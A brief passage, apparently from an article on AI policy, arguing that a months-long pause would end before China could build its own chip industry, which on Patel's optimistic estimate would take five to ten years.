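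A pause of that kind would last months, but even on Patel's optimistic view, China would need five to ten years to build a chip industry. Its cheaper data centres would therefore still be short of chips when the pause ended.
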